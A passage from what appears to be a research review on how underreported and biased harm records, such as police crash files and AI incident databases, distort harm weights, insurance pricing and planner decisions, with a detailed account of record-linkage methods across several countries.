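Such rates can mislead even when the records are better. For automated vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's count of 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. But the Standing General Order stopped covering many minor crashes in June 2025, and the calculation does not adjust for this. At the old rate, companies would have filed about 740 more reports in 2025. The new rule could explain a large part of that shortfall, since Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of earlier crashes too minor for the police.

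### Incident counts as harm weights and insurance prices

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to avoid several kinds of harm and sets the weight of each by its number of database entries. For harm type k, that number is roughly

N_k = E_k × h_k × q_k

where E is the amount of use, h is the number of harmful events per use, and q is the share of events that enter the database. None of the three measures how badly one event hurts somebody.

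Suppose chatbots give dangerous medical advice 1,000 times and lending models wrongly refuse 20,000 loans. A database that captures 10 per cent of the advice cases and 0.1 per cent of the refusals would have 100 entries about advice and 20 about loans. Weights based on these counts would make one case of bad advice five times as important as one wrongful refusal. Bad advice may well deserve a higher weight, but this ratio reflects what journalists choose to cover.

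Correcting q would not be enough. A cost function usually multiplies the weight of a harm by the chance that an action will cause it. If the weight already includes how common the harm is, frequency is counted twice, and the system will tolerate rare but severe harms too readily. The weights would also change as products became more popular. If use tripled while harm per use fell by almost half, as in the chatbot estimate, the weight would rise by about 70 per cent even though each event was no more harmful.

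Insurers face the same temptation because they have few claims to use in pricing AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds an index of how often advanced AI goes wrong relative to its use. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI and disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

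When the researchers removed any one series, the 2025 ratio was still between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level. But this check cannot detect an error that affects most of the series at once. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting grows as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest in individual failures. If the share of incidents that were recorded had halved over the two years, the true 2025 ratio would be about 39 per cent of its 2023 level instead of 20.

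Other errors have the opposite effect. The company disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, so they partly count harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when a company spends more on detection. The only comparison within a single company showed a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by 12 per cent.

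Trout and colleagues use the index to show direction, not to set prices. An insurer that set prices from it might cut the premium per use by 80 per cent. That would be a mistake if losses were becoming more severe, and Trout and colleagues give some reason to think they are. Early cases involved invented refund policies, while more recent ones include lawsuits over deaths. Ten expected claims of $1,000 each cost an insurer $10,000. If the number of claims falls by 80 per cent but the average claim rises to $100,000, the cost is $200,000. Trout and colleagues recommend setting prices by testing how well a system performs, since past incidents quickly become out of date.

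### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting could fill some of the gaps, but existing laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident excludes many harms, and no authority has to combine or publish the reports.

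California's law applies to a few leading AI developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that mandated AI-specific incident reporting, so developers without access to these regulators' files still have to rely mostly on the news for incident records.

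IIHS wants NHTSA to make every robotaxi company disclose its mileage, and researchers want the companies' crash reports to use the same injury scales as other federal databases. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios reported in July 2026 that the legislation had stalled in Congress.

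## What optimisation does to a biased harm estimate

An error in a harm estimate affects people only if it changes what an AI system does. A small error can reverse a choice that a larger one would leave unchanged, depending on whether the error is the same for every option and whether the system only ranks options by harm or also weighs harm against something else.

### Errors that multiply every estimate alike

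Suppose every harm estimate is k times the true value. The estimated risk of each path, which is the collision probability multiplied by the estimated harm, is then also k times the true risk, so the same path still has the lowest risk. If the true risks of two paths are 0.002 and 0.003 and k is 1.6, the estimated risks are 0.0032 and 0.0048, and the planner still takes the first path.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which errors in a reward function, the quantity a trained agent maximises, are harmless for a given use. They call multiplying a reward function by a positive number "positive linear scaling". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat reward functions as vectors and measure the angle between them, after removing differences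 that cannot affect behaviour. The angle is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order, so the angle between a function and a positively scaled copy of it is zero.

Missing records seldom multiply H by the same factor everywhere. Even if the police miss mild crashes at the same rate at every speed, the error multiplies the *odds* of serious injury, which raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. When the odds double in the pedestrian example, H rises by 85 per cent at 30 km/h (from 0.08 to 0.15) but by only 66 per cent at 50 km/h (from 0.21 to 0.34). Suppose one path has a 2.4 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian at 30 km/h and another has a 1 per cent chance at 50 km/h. The true risks are 0.0020 and 0.0021, so the slower path is slightly safer. With the doubled odds they are 0.0036 and 0.0034, so the faster path looks safer, though the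 choice reverses only because the true risks were so close.

### Speed, limits and constraints

Multiplying every harm estimate by the same factor changes behaviour once the planner adds risk to other costs. Suppose overtaking a cyclist adds 0.0015 to the risk cost and saves 0.0020 in travel-time cost, so the car overtakes. If every harm estimate is 1.6 times too high, the added risk becomes 0.0024 and the car stays behind. Engineers who adjust the weights until the car seems to drive sensibly may cancel part of this error without knowing it exists.

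A limit such as R_max has the same problem. If harm estimates are k times too high, the limit works as if it were R_max/k, and the planner rejects some paths that are safe enough. If the estimates are too low, the planner accepts paths that the limit should have ruled out. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that any car on the road must be allowed some risk of collision, or it faces the "freezing robot problem", in which no movement seems safe enough. Harm estimates that are too high bring a planner closer to that point.

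The factor cancels if the designers calculate the limit, R_max, with the same harm estimate, for example by averaging the estimated risk over recordings of human driving. It does not cancel if they take the limit from casualty statistics or the risks of other forms of transport.

Multiplying every harm estimate by the same factor can change even the ranking by risk alone in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, because its maximin term raises the worst possible harm to the power γ. A factor of k multiplies that term by k^γ but the average-risk and equality terms only by k. Suppose γ is 3 and the weights are all 1. On path A, the average-risk and equality terms add up to 0.012 and the worst possible harm is 0.1, so the total is 0.012 + 0.1³, or 0.013. On path B, they add up to 0.004 and the worst possible harm is 0.2, so the total is 0.004 + 0.2³, or 0.012. The planner chooses B because its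 total is lower. If all harm estimates are 1.6 times too high, the totals are about 0.023 for A and 0.039 for B, so it chooses A.

Training under a constraint is also sensitive to scale. If harm estimates are 40 per cent too low, an agent that appears to meet a risk limit of 0.6 may have a risk cost of 1.0 (ignoring the exponent γ). Li and Okhrin trained agents with both of these limits, so their results roughly indicate the effect of such an error. The average risk to other road users was 0.071 with the limit at 0.6, 0.088 at 0.75 and 0.099 at 1.0, a rise of about 40 per cent overall. But each average has a spread of at least ±0.07. The pattern also did not hold for the agent that considered only its own car's risk. Li and Okhrin describe its risk to others as falling with tighter limits, but their figures go from 0.119 up to 0.157 and then down to 0.099.

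They also trained agents without a limit by subtracting the risk cost from the reward. In that design, halving every harm estimate halves the penalty for dangerous driving.

### Errors that differ between road users

This example uses invented probabilities and harms. A car must choose between two paths. One has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 0.30, and the other has a 2 per cent chance of hitting another car, with a harm of 0.12 to its occupants.

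| | Chance of collision | True harm | True risk | Risk if only the car's harm is inflated 1.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cyclist | 1% | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Towards the car | 2% | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.0038 |

With the true values, the planner takes the path towards the other car. If missing records of mild car crashes inflate only the car's figure, by the factor of 1.6 estimated earlier from US data, the planner shifts the risk to the cyclist. If both figures were 1.6 times too high, it would still make the right choice.

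The planner changes its choice when the ratio of the two errors exceeds the ratio of the two true risks. Here the true risks differ by a factor of 1.25, so inflating the car's figure by 20 per cent would not change the choice, but inflating it by 30 per cent would.

The cost of the wrong choice also has a ceiling. Suppose every risk estimate lies between a and b times the true risk. Then

a × R_chosen ≤ estimate for the chosen path ≤ estimate for the best path ≤ b × R_best

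so the chosen path has at most b/a times the risk of the best one, however many paths the planner compares. If the errors range from none to a factor of 1.6, the planner never accepts more than 60 per cent extra risk. In the example it accepts 25 per cent extra. But every car with the same software makes the mistake in the same direction. If a fleet faced this choice 10,000 times, it would seriously injure about 30 cyclists instead of 24 car occupants.

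This particular reversal is less likely in practice for two reasons. First, it requires a planner that puts little weight on the maximin term, which would still favour the path towards the car because 0.30 is larger than even the inflated 0.19. Second, real records may err the other way, because the police seem to miss a larger share of crashes that injure pedestrians than of crashes that injure drivers. If the same is true of cyclists, the planner could protect them even in some cases where the car's occupants faced the greater risk.

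### Choosing the most underestimated option

Even if harm estimates are right on average, a planner that picks the lowest of many tends to pick one that is too low. The same thing happens in auctions, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, because the highest bidder is often somebody who overestimated the value of the prize.

Suppose 100 paths are equally harmful and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the largest of 100 such errors as 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, on average. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the lowest estimate is on average 2.51 standard deviations too low. If each path has a true risk of 0.0050 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.0005, the path chosen for having the lowest estimate will appear to have a risk of about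 0.0037.

In this case the choice does no damage, because all the paths are equally harmful. As *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes of randomised experiments, regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, depends only on which option is chosen and not on its estimated value. The wrong estimate matters when the planner compares it with a limit. Suppose the limit, R_max, is 0.0040, so that all 100 paths should fail. Each path has a 2.3 per cent chance of an error large enough to let it pass, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 90 per cent. A finer search that generated more candidate paths would raise that chance further.

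If the options' true values differ, a planner can also choose the wrong one. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their 2006 paper on this "optimizer's curse", give results for three options with independent errors. When the options have the same true value, the chosen one is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than it seemed. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. Because of a simulation mistake, the original paper had put the shortfall at one standard deviation apart at only 0.22.

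Uneven records make the problem worse, because estimates based on few cases have larger errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 paths could lead to common types of crash, and the other 50 to rare types whose estimates have three times the standard deviation. The lowest estimate will almost always belong to a rare type, even if the rare types are truly more harmful by one standard deviation of the common types' estimates. A planner can therefore favour the types of crash with the poorest records.

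### Errors that the options share

The figure of 2.5 standard deviations is close to a worst case for a driving planner, because errors in H are not independent across candidate paths. All the paths get their harm estimates from the same curve, which has only a few coefficients in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. If the curve underestimates harm to pedestrians at 40 km/h, it does so for every path that might hit a pedestrian at that speed.

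Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two kinds of error. In their model, which measures gains instead of harms, the estimate for option k is

estimate_k = true value_k + c + η_k

where c is an error common to all the options and η_k is specific to one of them. The common error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it has no effect on which one is the lowest. Only the specific errors produce the optimizer's curse. If a share ρ of the error variance is common and the options are equally harmful, the underestimate shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

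| Number of options | All errors independent | Half of the variance shared | 99% of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.94 | 0.27 |

The shared error remains, however. If all the errors in the R_max example were shared, the chance that at least one unsafe path passes would fall from 90 per cent to 2.3 per cent, but whenever one passed, all 100 would. A fitted curve also keeps its error from one trip to the next, so an unlucky fit would break the limit every time the situation came up, until someone refitted the curve.

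An error in one shared coefficient can also affect the options differently. For example, when slow crashes are missing from the records, estimated harm can rise too little with speed. Adding candidate paths then gives the planner more chances to accept a higher speed in return for a slightly lower collision probability, and does not average out the error.

Hu and Tang also measured the curse in working AI systems, though not in ones that estimate harm. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better on a small set of test questions. Competing rewrites shared roughly half of their error variance. With 16 test questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. For the first accepted rewrites, the formula predicted an average overstatement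 of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1, but the prediction was off by as much as six points in individual settings.

This gap came from chance, so adding questions reduced it. More crash reports would reduce the chance errors in a harm curve, but not the errors caused by crashes that the police never record. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from a reported gain by using 64 questions that were not used in the selection. Crash reports held back from training would not remove the bias from a harm estimate, because they are missing the same kinds of crashes as the training data.

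### Accurate models that lead to bad choices

A model with a very small average error can still be unsafe to optimise, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In their example, a decision-maker sets a treatment anywhere from 0 to 1. Its true value rises in a straight line to a peak just short of 1, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data from a randomised experiment fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line is close to the truth almost everywhere, but it is highest at 1, so the decision-maker chooses 1, where the true value is zero.

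If the peak is at 0.97, the line's typical error (the root mean squared error) is a tenth of the peak value. At the chosen point, the line predicts 98.5 per cent of the peak value, but the true value is zero. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the typical error arbitrarily small, but the choice remains just as bad.

The ceiling of b/a from the cyclist example does not apply here, because the ratio between the estimate and the truth has no limit at the chosen point. A harm model could fail in the same way if the records contain few collisions of some kind, such as impacts at an angle that human drivers rarely produce, and the model greatly underestimates their harm. The error would barely affect the model's average accuracy, but a planner that treats these collisions as nearly harmless would do less to avoid them than human drivers do.

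Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the example is extreme, because the value collapses over a tiny range. They argue that real problems have many more inputs and so more places where a model can be wrong. To test this, they simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, a task for which several countries have used algorithms. They built the data so that no assignment could improve employment over a random one. The standard method fitted a model to predict who would find work in which city, chose the assignments with the highest predicted employment, and used a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were about 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero.

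This does not mean that the real algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates without such a model and again found gains. It does mean that a large predicted gain is weak evidence when it comes from the kind of model that guided the choice. For a planner that minimises harm, the corresponding equation is

estimated harm of the chosen paths = their true harm + average error of the model on those paths

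The planner searches for paths with a low sum, and it can find them by making either term low. Training a second model on separate data does not help if both models have the same bias. Geisslinger and colleagues, and Li and Okhrin, used the harm equation itself to calculate the reductions in risk they reported, so those reductions could be too large.

### Changing the mix of crashes

A fitted harm curve is most reliable for the kinds of crash in its training data, but a planner that uses it will change which crashes happen. Language model researchers have studied this problem closely. They often fit a reward model to human ratings of answers and then train the language model to get high rewards, which makes it produce answers unlike the rated ones.

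*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the best policy when training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. This policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If the reward is minus a harm estimate, and the estimate's errors are normal, with standard deviation σ, and unrelated to the true harm, the average error of the chosen options becomes −σ²/β. With σ = 0.02 and β = 0.02, the system underestimates the harm of its own choices by 0.02 on average. Halving β doubles the underestimate to 0.04, even if the harm model and its records stay the same.

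One remedy is to refit the reward model as behaviour changes, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this significantly improved summaries and chatbot answers over existing methods. The method requires knowing the probability that the original model would have produced each training example. The equivalent for driving would be the rate at which human drivers have each kind of collision, including unreported ones, and crash files do not contain that rate.

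### Harms that the objective leaves out

The best-known theory of imperfect objectives deals with harms that the objective omits rather than harms that it measures badly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Because resources are limited, improving one attribute eventually means worsening another. They prove that if the agent optimises until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give the exact conditions under which people's true utility must eventually fall below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

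They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system takes resources from the other two.

An injury with no weight in the cost function fits this model. If H measures only the chance of a MAIS3+ injury, nothing in H makes a planner avoid a broken wrist unless the same path also risks a MAIS3+ injury. But the theorems do not cover an injury that police record 60 per cent of the time, because it still has some weight. A planner that chooses among a limited set of two-second paths also cannot increase an omitted harm indefinitely. For such a planner, the theory is a better guide to which harms will be neglected than to how bad the result will be.

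Karwowski and colleagues studied objectives that are wrong without omitting anything in particular. They generated small artificial environments and random pairs of reward functions, treated one of each pair as the truth, and trained agents on blends of the two. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimisation than at some earlier stage. They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and full optimisation leads to a corner. A small error in the reward leaves the agent at the right corner, but once the angle between the true reward and the one being optimised passes a critical value, the agent jumps to another corner. The cyclist example behaves similarly, as nothing changes until the error reaches 25 per cent, and then the result reverses completely. The 19.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to harm estimates,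 because errors in crash records are not random blends.

### Evidence from systems trained on harm records

The clearest measured case of a biased record changing real decisions is in health care, where an algorithm that predicted medical costs ranked healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The evidence on unequal reporting and patrol feedback in policing comes from simulations.

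For driving, these effects have so far only been derived mathematically. Geisslinger and colleagues evaluated all the planners in their simulations with one version of the harm model. Li and Okhrin varied the risk limit and the agent's design, but also kept the harm equation fixed. The reversal between the cyclist and the car therefore comes from arithmetic alone, as does the figure of 2.5 standard deviations when applied to harm estimates.

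Researchers could test the reversal in simulation, because Geisslinger and colleagues published their code and scenario results. They could fit the harm curve several times, assuming different reporting rates for drivers and cyclists, then run the same scenarios with each version and count how often the chosen path changes. An error of a factor of 1.6 can reverse a choice based on risk alone only when the competing risks are within that factor of each other, and the published averages don't show how often that happens.

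## What linking and validating records shows

Researchers can check harm records by linking them to a second source on the same crashes. This can show which cases each source lacks, and whether more pedestrians than drivers are missing. But linkage also introduces errors, which can be larger for one group than for another.

### How researchers match two records

Deterministic linkage matches records by fixed rules. If both files contain a health-insurance number, the rule may require only that the numbers match. Otherwise it may require the same surname and date of birth, and a hospital admission within three days of the crash. A strict rule misses true matches when records contain typing errors, but loosening it can link records that belong to different people.

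Probabilistic linkage scores how alike two records are. Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality Assessment of Pedestrian, Bicyclist, and Motorcycle Crashes in Michigan*, explain the method and apply it to police and ambulance records. The analyst first removes duplicates and puts dates and other details into a common format. Next comes blocking, which means comparing only records that share some basic detail, such as the county and month. The analyst then compares each pair field by field. For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they concern the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they concern different people. In the standard form, the field's match weight is

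log₂(m / u) if the records agree, or log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)) if they disagree

The analyst adds up the weights and accepts pairs above a cut-off. This table uses invented values of m and u:

| Field | m | u | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.95 | 0.033 | +4.8 | −4.3 |
| Age | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −4.6 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |

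Suppose an ambulance takes an injured man to hospital, and the police file lists 500 people hurt in that county that month, including him. Before any comparison, the odds that a given police record is his are 1 to 499. If that record agrees with his hospital record on date, age and sex, the weights add up to 11.3. This multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of 11.3, or about 2,500, so the chance that the match is correct is 83 per cent.

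If the officer wrote down the wrong age, the total for the man's own police record is 2.5 and the chance that it is his is about 1 per cent, so the analyst would reject a true match. If both files also contained his surname, the total would be 12.4 and the chance 92 per cent, even with the wrong age. These calculations assume that errors in different fields are unrelated.

### Why a failed match is not proof of a missing report

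Linkage creates a new bias when it fails more often for one group. If false matches are rare,

share of patients matched = share in the police file × share of true matches found

Suppose the police record 70 per cent of injured drivers and the same share of injured pedestrians. An officer usually copies a driver's details from a licence but may know little about a pedestrian whom an ambulance has taken away. If linkage finds every driver's record but only 80 per cent of the pedestrians' records, it matches 70 per cent of injured drivers and 56 per cent of injured pedestrians. The police would then appear to miss a larger share of pedestrians, although they miss 30 per cent of each group.

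Without access to names, Bowman and colleagues matched ambulance patients in Michigan from 2018 to 2021 to police reports by date, age, sex, county and an optional ambulance code. They found a police record for 78 per cent of motorcyclists, 60 per cent of pedestrians and 50 per cent of cyclists, but they warn that these figures do not measure underreporting.

One reason is that ambulance crews had coded 2,426 of the 4,915 cyclists as hurt in "nontraffic" accidents, which would not normally need a police crash report. Yet 799 of these cyclists matched a police report, so crews and police probably use the term differently. Of the other cyclists, 66 per cent matched, a higher share than for pedestrians. The ambulance codes have no nontraffic category for pedestrians, so an analyst cannot separate out their nontraffic accidents in the same way.

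Among counties with more than 30 injured cyclists, the matched share for cyclists also ranged from 9 per cent in Ionia County (3 of 33) to 98 per cent in Mackinac County (171 of 174). Bowman and colleagues suspect underreporting in Ionia but found no consistent difference between rural and urban counties.

### Three files in British Columbia

In *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*, Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues compared police reports, insurance claims and hospital admissions in British Columbia for 2015 to 2019. Every vehicle owner in the province must buy basic cover from the same insurer, so that insurer's claims records are unusually complete.

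The linkage had two steps. A data centre first used probabilistic matching to connect each record to a directory of the province's residents. The researchers then applied a deterministic rule, treating two records as the same injury if they concerned the same resident and their dates were within three days of each other. They counted only injuries that involved a motor vehicle and that at least one source classed as serious:

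| | Drivers | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries in any source | 48,198 | 2,641 | 6,258 |
| Share in insurance claims | 95.7% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Share in police reports | 12.4% | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| Share in hospital admissions | 10.1% | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| People admitted to hospital | 4,850 | 751 | 2,305 |
| Share of these in insurance claims | 72.0% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| Share of these in police reports | 61.4% | 45.8% | 48.1% |

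The insurer appears to have nearly every seriously injured driver largely because it defines "serious" more broadly than the police do. For the police, a serious injury means an overnight hospital stay or a death. The insurer's adjusters use their own list of injuries, and they class an otherwise minor injury as serious if it affects the spine. Only 7.6 per cent of the drivers with "serious" claims had a matching hospital admission, compared with 34.6 per cent of the pedestrians. The bottom rows are a fairer test because they show how many hospital patients appear in each of the other files. The insurer missed more than a quarter of these patients in every group.

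The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between groups. Among drivers admitted to hospital, those who had recently received income assistance had 2.5 times the odds of being missing from both the police and the insurance files, after adjustment for age, sex and place of residence. Among all seriously injured drivers, police reports covered 21.5 per cent of those who had recently received income assistance and 11.8 per cent of the others. Police seem to record poorer drivers more fully in this second comparison, but most of the other drivers are in the data only because they made an insurance claim.

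Overall, 24 per cent of hospitalised drivers were in neither file. The published figures imply that roughly half of drivers aged 65 or over were missing from both, compared with fewer than a tenth of those aged 45 to 54. The odds of being in neither file were 4.7 times as high for drivers from the north of the province as for drivers from the Fraser region, near Vancouver. Among pedestrians, the odds were three times as high for those on income assistance and roughly twice as high for those under 16. Branion-Calles and colleagues also describe child cyclists as more likely to be missing, but their adjusted estimate ranges from 22 per cent lower odds to 3.5 times the odds.

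Failed matches could explain why the police appear to have recorded a smaller share of hospitalised pedestrians than of hospitalised drivers. The data centre connected every driver's police record to the directory, but it could not connect 625 of the 2,283 police records of seriously injured pedestrians, so those 625 could not match a hospital admission even if the pedestrian had been admitted. If half of them belonged to pedestrians in the hospital file, police coverage of hospitalised pedestrians would rise from 48 to 62 per cent, about the same as for drivers. A half is plausible, since two-thirds of the pedestrians' police records that did connect to the directory matched an admission.

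Branion-Calles and colleagues acknowledge that unconnected records may have lowered their coverage rates. These records also inflate the total, because the study counts each one as a separate injury. The 6,258 pedestrian injuries include 1,403 unconnected records, so the true number of pedestrians in the three files could be as low as 4,855.

The study also leaves out several kinds of harm. Police reports often lacked identifying details for passengers, so the researchers excluded all passengers. They could not include people who were treated in emergency departments and sent home, because most emergency departments do not record how an injury happened. They also left out falls and bicycle crashes that did not involve a motor vehicle, although earlier research in Vancouver found that motor vehicles were involved in only about a quarter of the cyclist and pedestrian injuries seen in emergency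 departments.

### Who is missing in San Francisco and New Jersey

Better identifying details make failed matches less likely. *What is counted counts* (Soltani, Schwarcz and colleagues, 2022) used the names and birth dates that San Francisco's health department held for people hurt in the city between 2013 and 2015. The software compared names by sound, so names spelled differently could still match, and allowed one typing error in the date of birth. It gave more weight to agreement on rare values than on common ones. Accepted pairs of records had, on average, a 99.4 per cent chance of being correct, although at least one had only a 4 per cent chance.

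The police had 11,403 records and the hospital and ambulance services had 10,223, but only 4,415 people were in both. Police records matched 34 per cent of hospital records for cyclists, 38 per cent for vehicle occupants, 54 per cent for motorcyclists and 61 per cent for pedestrians. The difference between cyclists and pedestrians remained after adjustment for injury severity.

Some of these patients would not be expected in the police file. A cyclist who falls without hitting a motor vehicle may not need a crash report, and the state highway patrol, not the city police, records freeway crashes. The researchers also left out reports made later at a police station. These gaps are less likely to explain why records were missing for the most serious injuries. Of 367 patients with an Injury Severity Score above 15, a common threshold for critical injury, 90 had no matching city police record.

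Soltani and colleagues found that patients without a police record were more often Hispanic or Black than people who appeared only in police records. This comparison mixes two ways of recording race, because hospital patients can often state their own race while police officers judge it by eye. Among the same 4,415 people, the hospital recorded 20 per cent as Hispanic and the police recorded 16 per cent.

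Using only the hospital's categories avoids that problem. In the published counts, 37 per cent of Hispanic patients, 39 per cent of Black patients, and 45 per cent of both White and Asian patients matched a police record. The linked data therefore do show a gap, but its cause is uncertain. Soltani and colleagues suggest that people who distrust the police may be less likely to report a crash. The groups may also differ in how they travel and how badly they are hurt. Matching names by sound may also work less well for some languages, although the team had adapted its method to Chinese names as well as English ones.

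The New Jersey Safety and Health Outcomes data warehouse shows a similar pattern across a whole state. Researchers counted 262,338 people with a crash injury in hospital or police records for 2016 and 2017. Hospital records contained 64 per cent of them and police reports 63 per cent, but only 27 per cent were in both. Hospital records included a larger share of people aged 65 or over, Black and Hispanic people, cyclists, motorcyclists and people with more severe injuries than police reports did. However, some people who appear only in police reports may not have been hurt.

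In Michigan, police officers and ambulance crews recorded the same race for 77 per cent of matched pedestrians and 88 per cent of matched motorcyclists, with no sign that the mismatches favoured any one category. Random mistakes like these usually make real differences between groups look smaller.

### Missing crashes on the map

San Francisco used the linked data to update its high-injury network, the set of streets where severe and fatal crashes are concentrated. The network guides spending on safer streets and has informed the city's policy on where companies may test delivery robots on the pavement. But most patients who appeared solely in hospital or ambulance records could not be mapped. Soltani and colleagues had a crash location for only 18 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent of the people in both files.

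In *Equitable Estimation of Accurate High Injury Networks (HINs) for Vulnerable Road Users*, Pande, Majumdar and Kantorowski (2026) used ambulance and police records to make separate maps of 2023 pedestrian and bicycle crashes in San Luis Obispo, California. The ambulance map showed a cluster around the university campus that was largely absent from the police map, while the police map showed more crashes on some main roads. A city that relied on the police map alone would probably overlook the streets around the campus. The researchers did not match individual patients across the two sets of records, so they could not say how many people were missing from both.

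In San Francisco, researchers collected crash reports from emergency calls between mid-April and the end of July 2025 and matched them by hand to the city's crash file. They found a match for 48.1 per cent of the calls. The share ranged from 60 per cent in the Mission police district to 41 per cent in Bayview, and was generally higher in dense, commercial districts.

The unmatched calls are a poor measure of underreporting, because the city's file contains only crashes that injured somebody. If 40 of every 100 calls were about crashes without injuries, the file should contain the other 60. It has 48, so the police would have missed 20 per cent of the injury crashes, not 52 per cent. Differences between districts could also reflect how often crashes there injure people.

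Pande and colleagues found no significant effect of neighbourhood income or racial make-up on whether a call had a match. This is weak evidence, because the data cover less than four months and the regression could not estimate some of its other terms precisely. The finding also does not contradict the San Francisco hospital data, which describe the patient's race rather than the racial make-up of the neighbourhood where the crash happened.

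### Coverage in Pakistan and Nepal

Police coverage can be far lower than in these North American files. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* (Bhatti, Razzak and colleagues, 2011) matched the three sets of records for a 196-kilometre highway between Karachi and Hala in Pakistan. In 2008 the police recorded 23 per cent of the 119 known deaths and 11 per cent of the 1,095 known non-fatal injuries. The emergency departments of five large Karachi hospitals recorded only about half of the deaths and half of the injuries.

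Because the police recorded deaths more fully than injuries, crashes looked deadlier in their file. It had 19 deaths per 100 casualties, compared with 10 in the ambulance records and 9 in the hospital records. Pedestrians and motorcyclists made up 8 per cent of casualties in the police file but 43 per cent in the hospital records. A third of the police records had no name, but when the researchers also accepted matches based on other details, the totals fell by only 4 deaths and 73 injuries, so failed matches probably explain little of the low police coverage.

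Another way to validate police data is to ask people who live beside the road to record crashes as they happen. For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, Khadka, Parkin and colleagues (2022) recruited six shopkeepers along three stretches of highway. Over a year, the shopkeepers recorded 110 crashes and the police recorded 23, and 16 crashes were in both sets. The police therefore recorded about 20 per cent of the 117 known crashes.

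The police recorded all eight known deaths, while the shopkeepers recorded five, probably because they counted only people who died at the scene. But the police recorded only 13 of the 66 severe injuries and 6 of the 84 minor ones. According to the shopkeepers, police officers attended 46 of the crashes, yet 33 of those were missing from the police records. Khadka and colleagues suggest that the people involved may have negotiated a settlement.

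### Reporting thresholds

Some crashes are missing from state crash files because the law does not require a report. US states generally require a police report if somebody is hurt, but their thresholds for property damage range from none to $3,000. A crash that causes $1,200 in damage can therefore be reportable in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

Suppose two states each have 100 injury crashes and 900 damage-only crashes, 500 of which cause less than $3,000 in damage. If people report every crash the law requires them to, the state with no reporting threshold records all 1,000 crashes, and 10 per cent of them involve injuries. The state with a $3,000 threshold for damage-only crashes records 500, and 20 per cent of them involve injuries. A model trained on both states' records without a variable for the threshold could wrongly attribute this difference to roads, weather or types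 of car.

The same thing can happen within one state over time. Raising the threshold removes minor crashes from the file, so the remaining crashes look more severe on average. If the threshold stays fixed while repair costs rise, more minor crashes gradually enter the file.

### Estimating the crashes on no list

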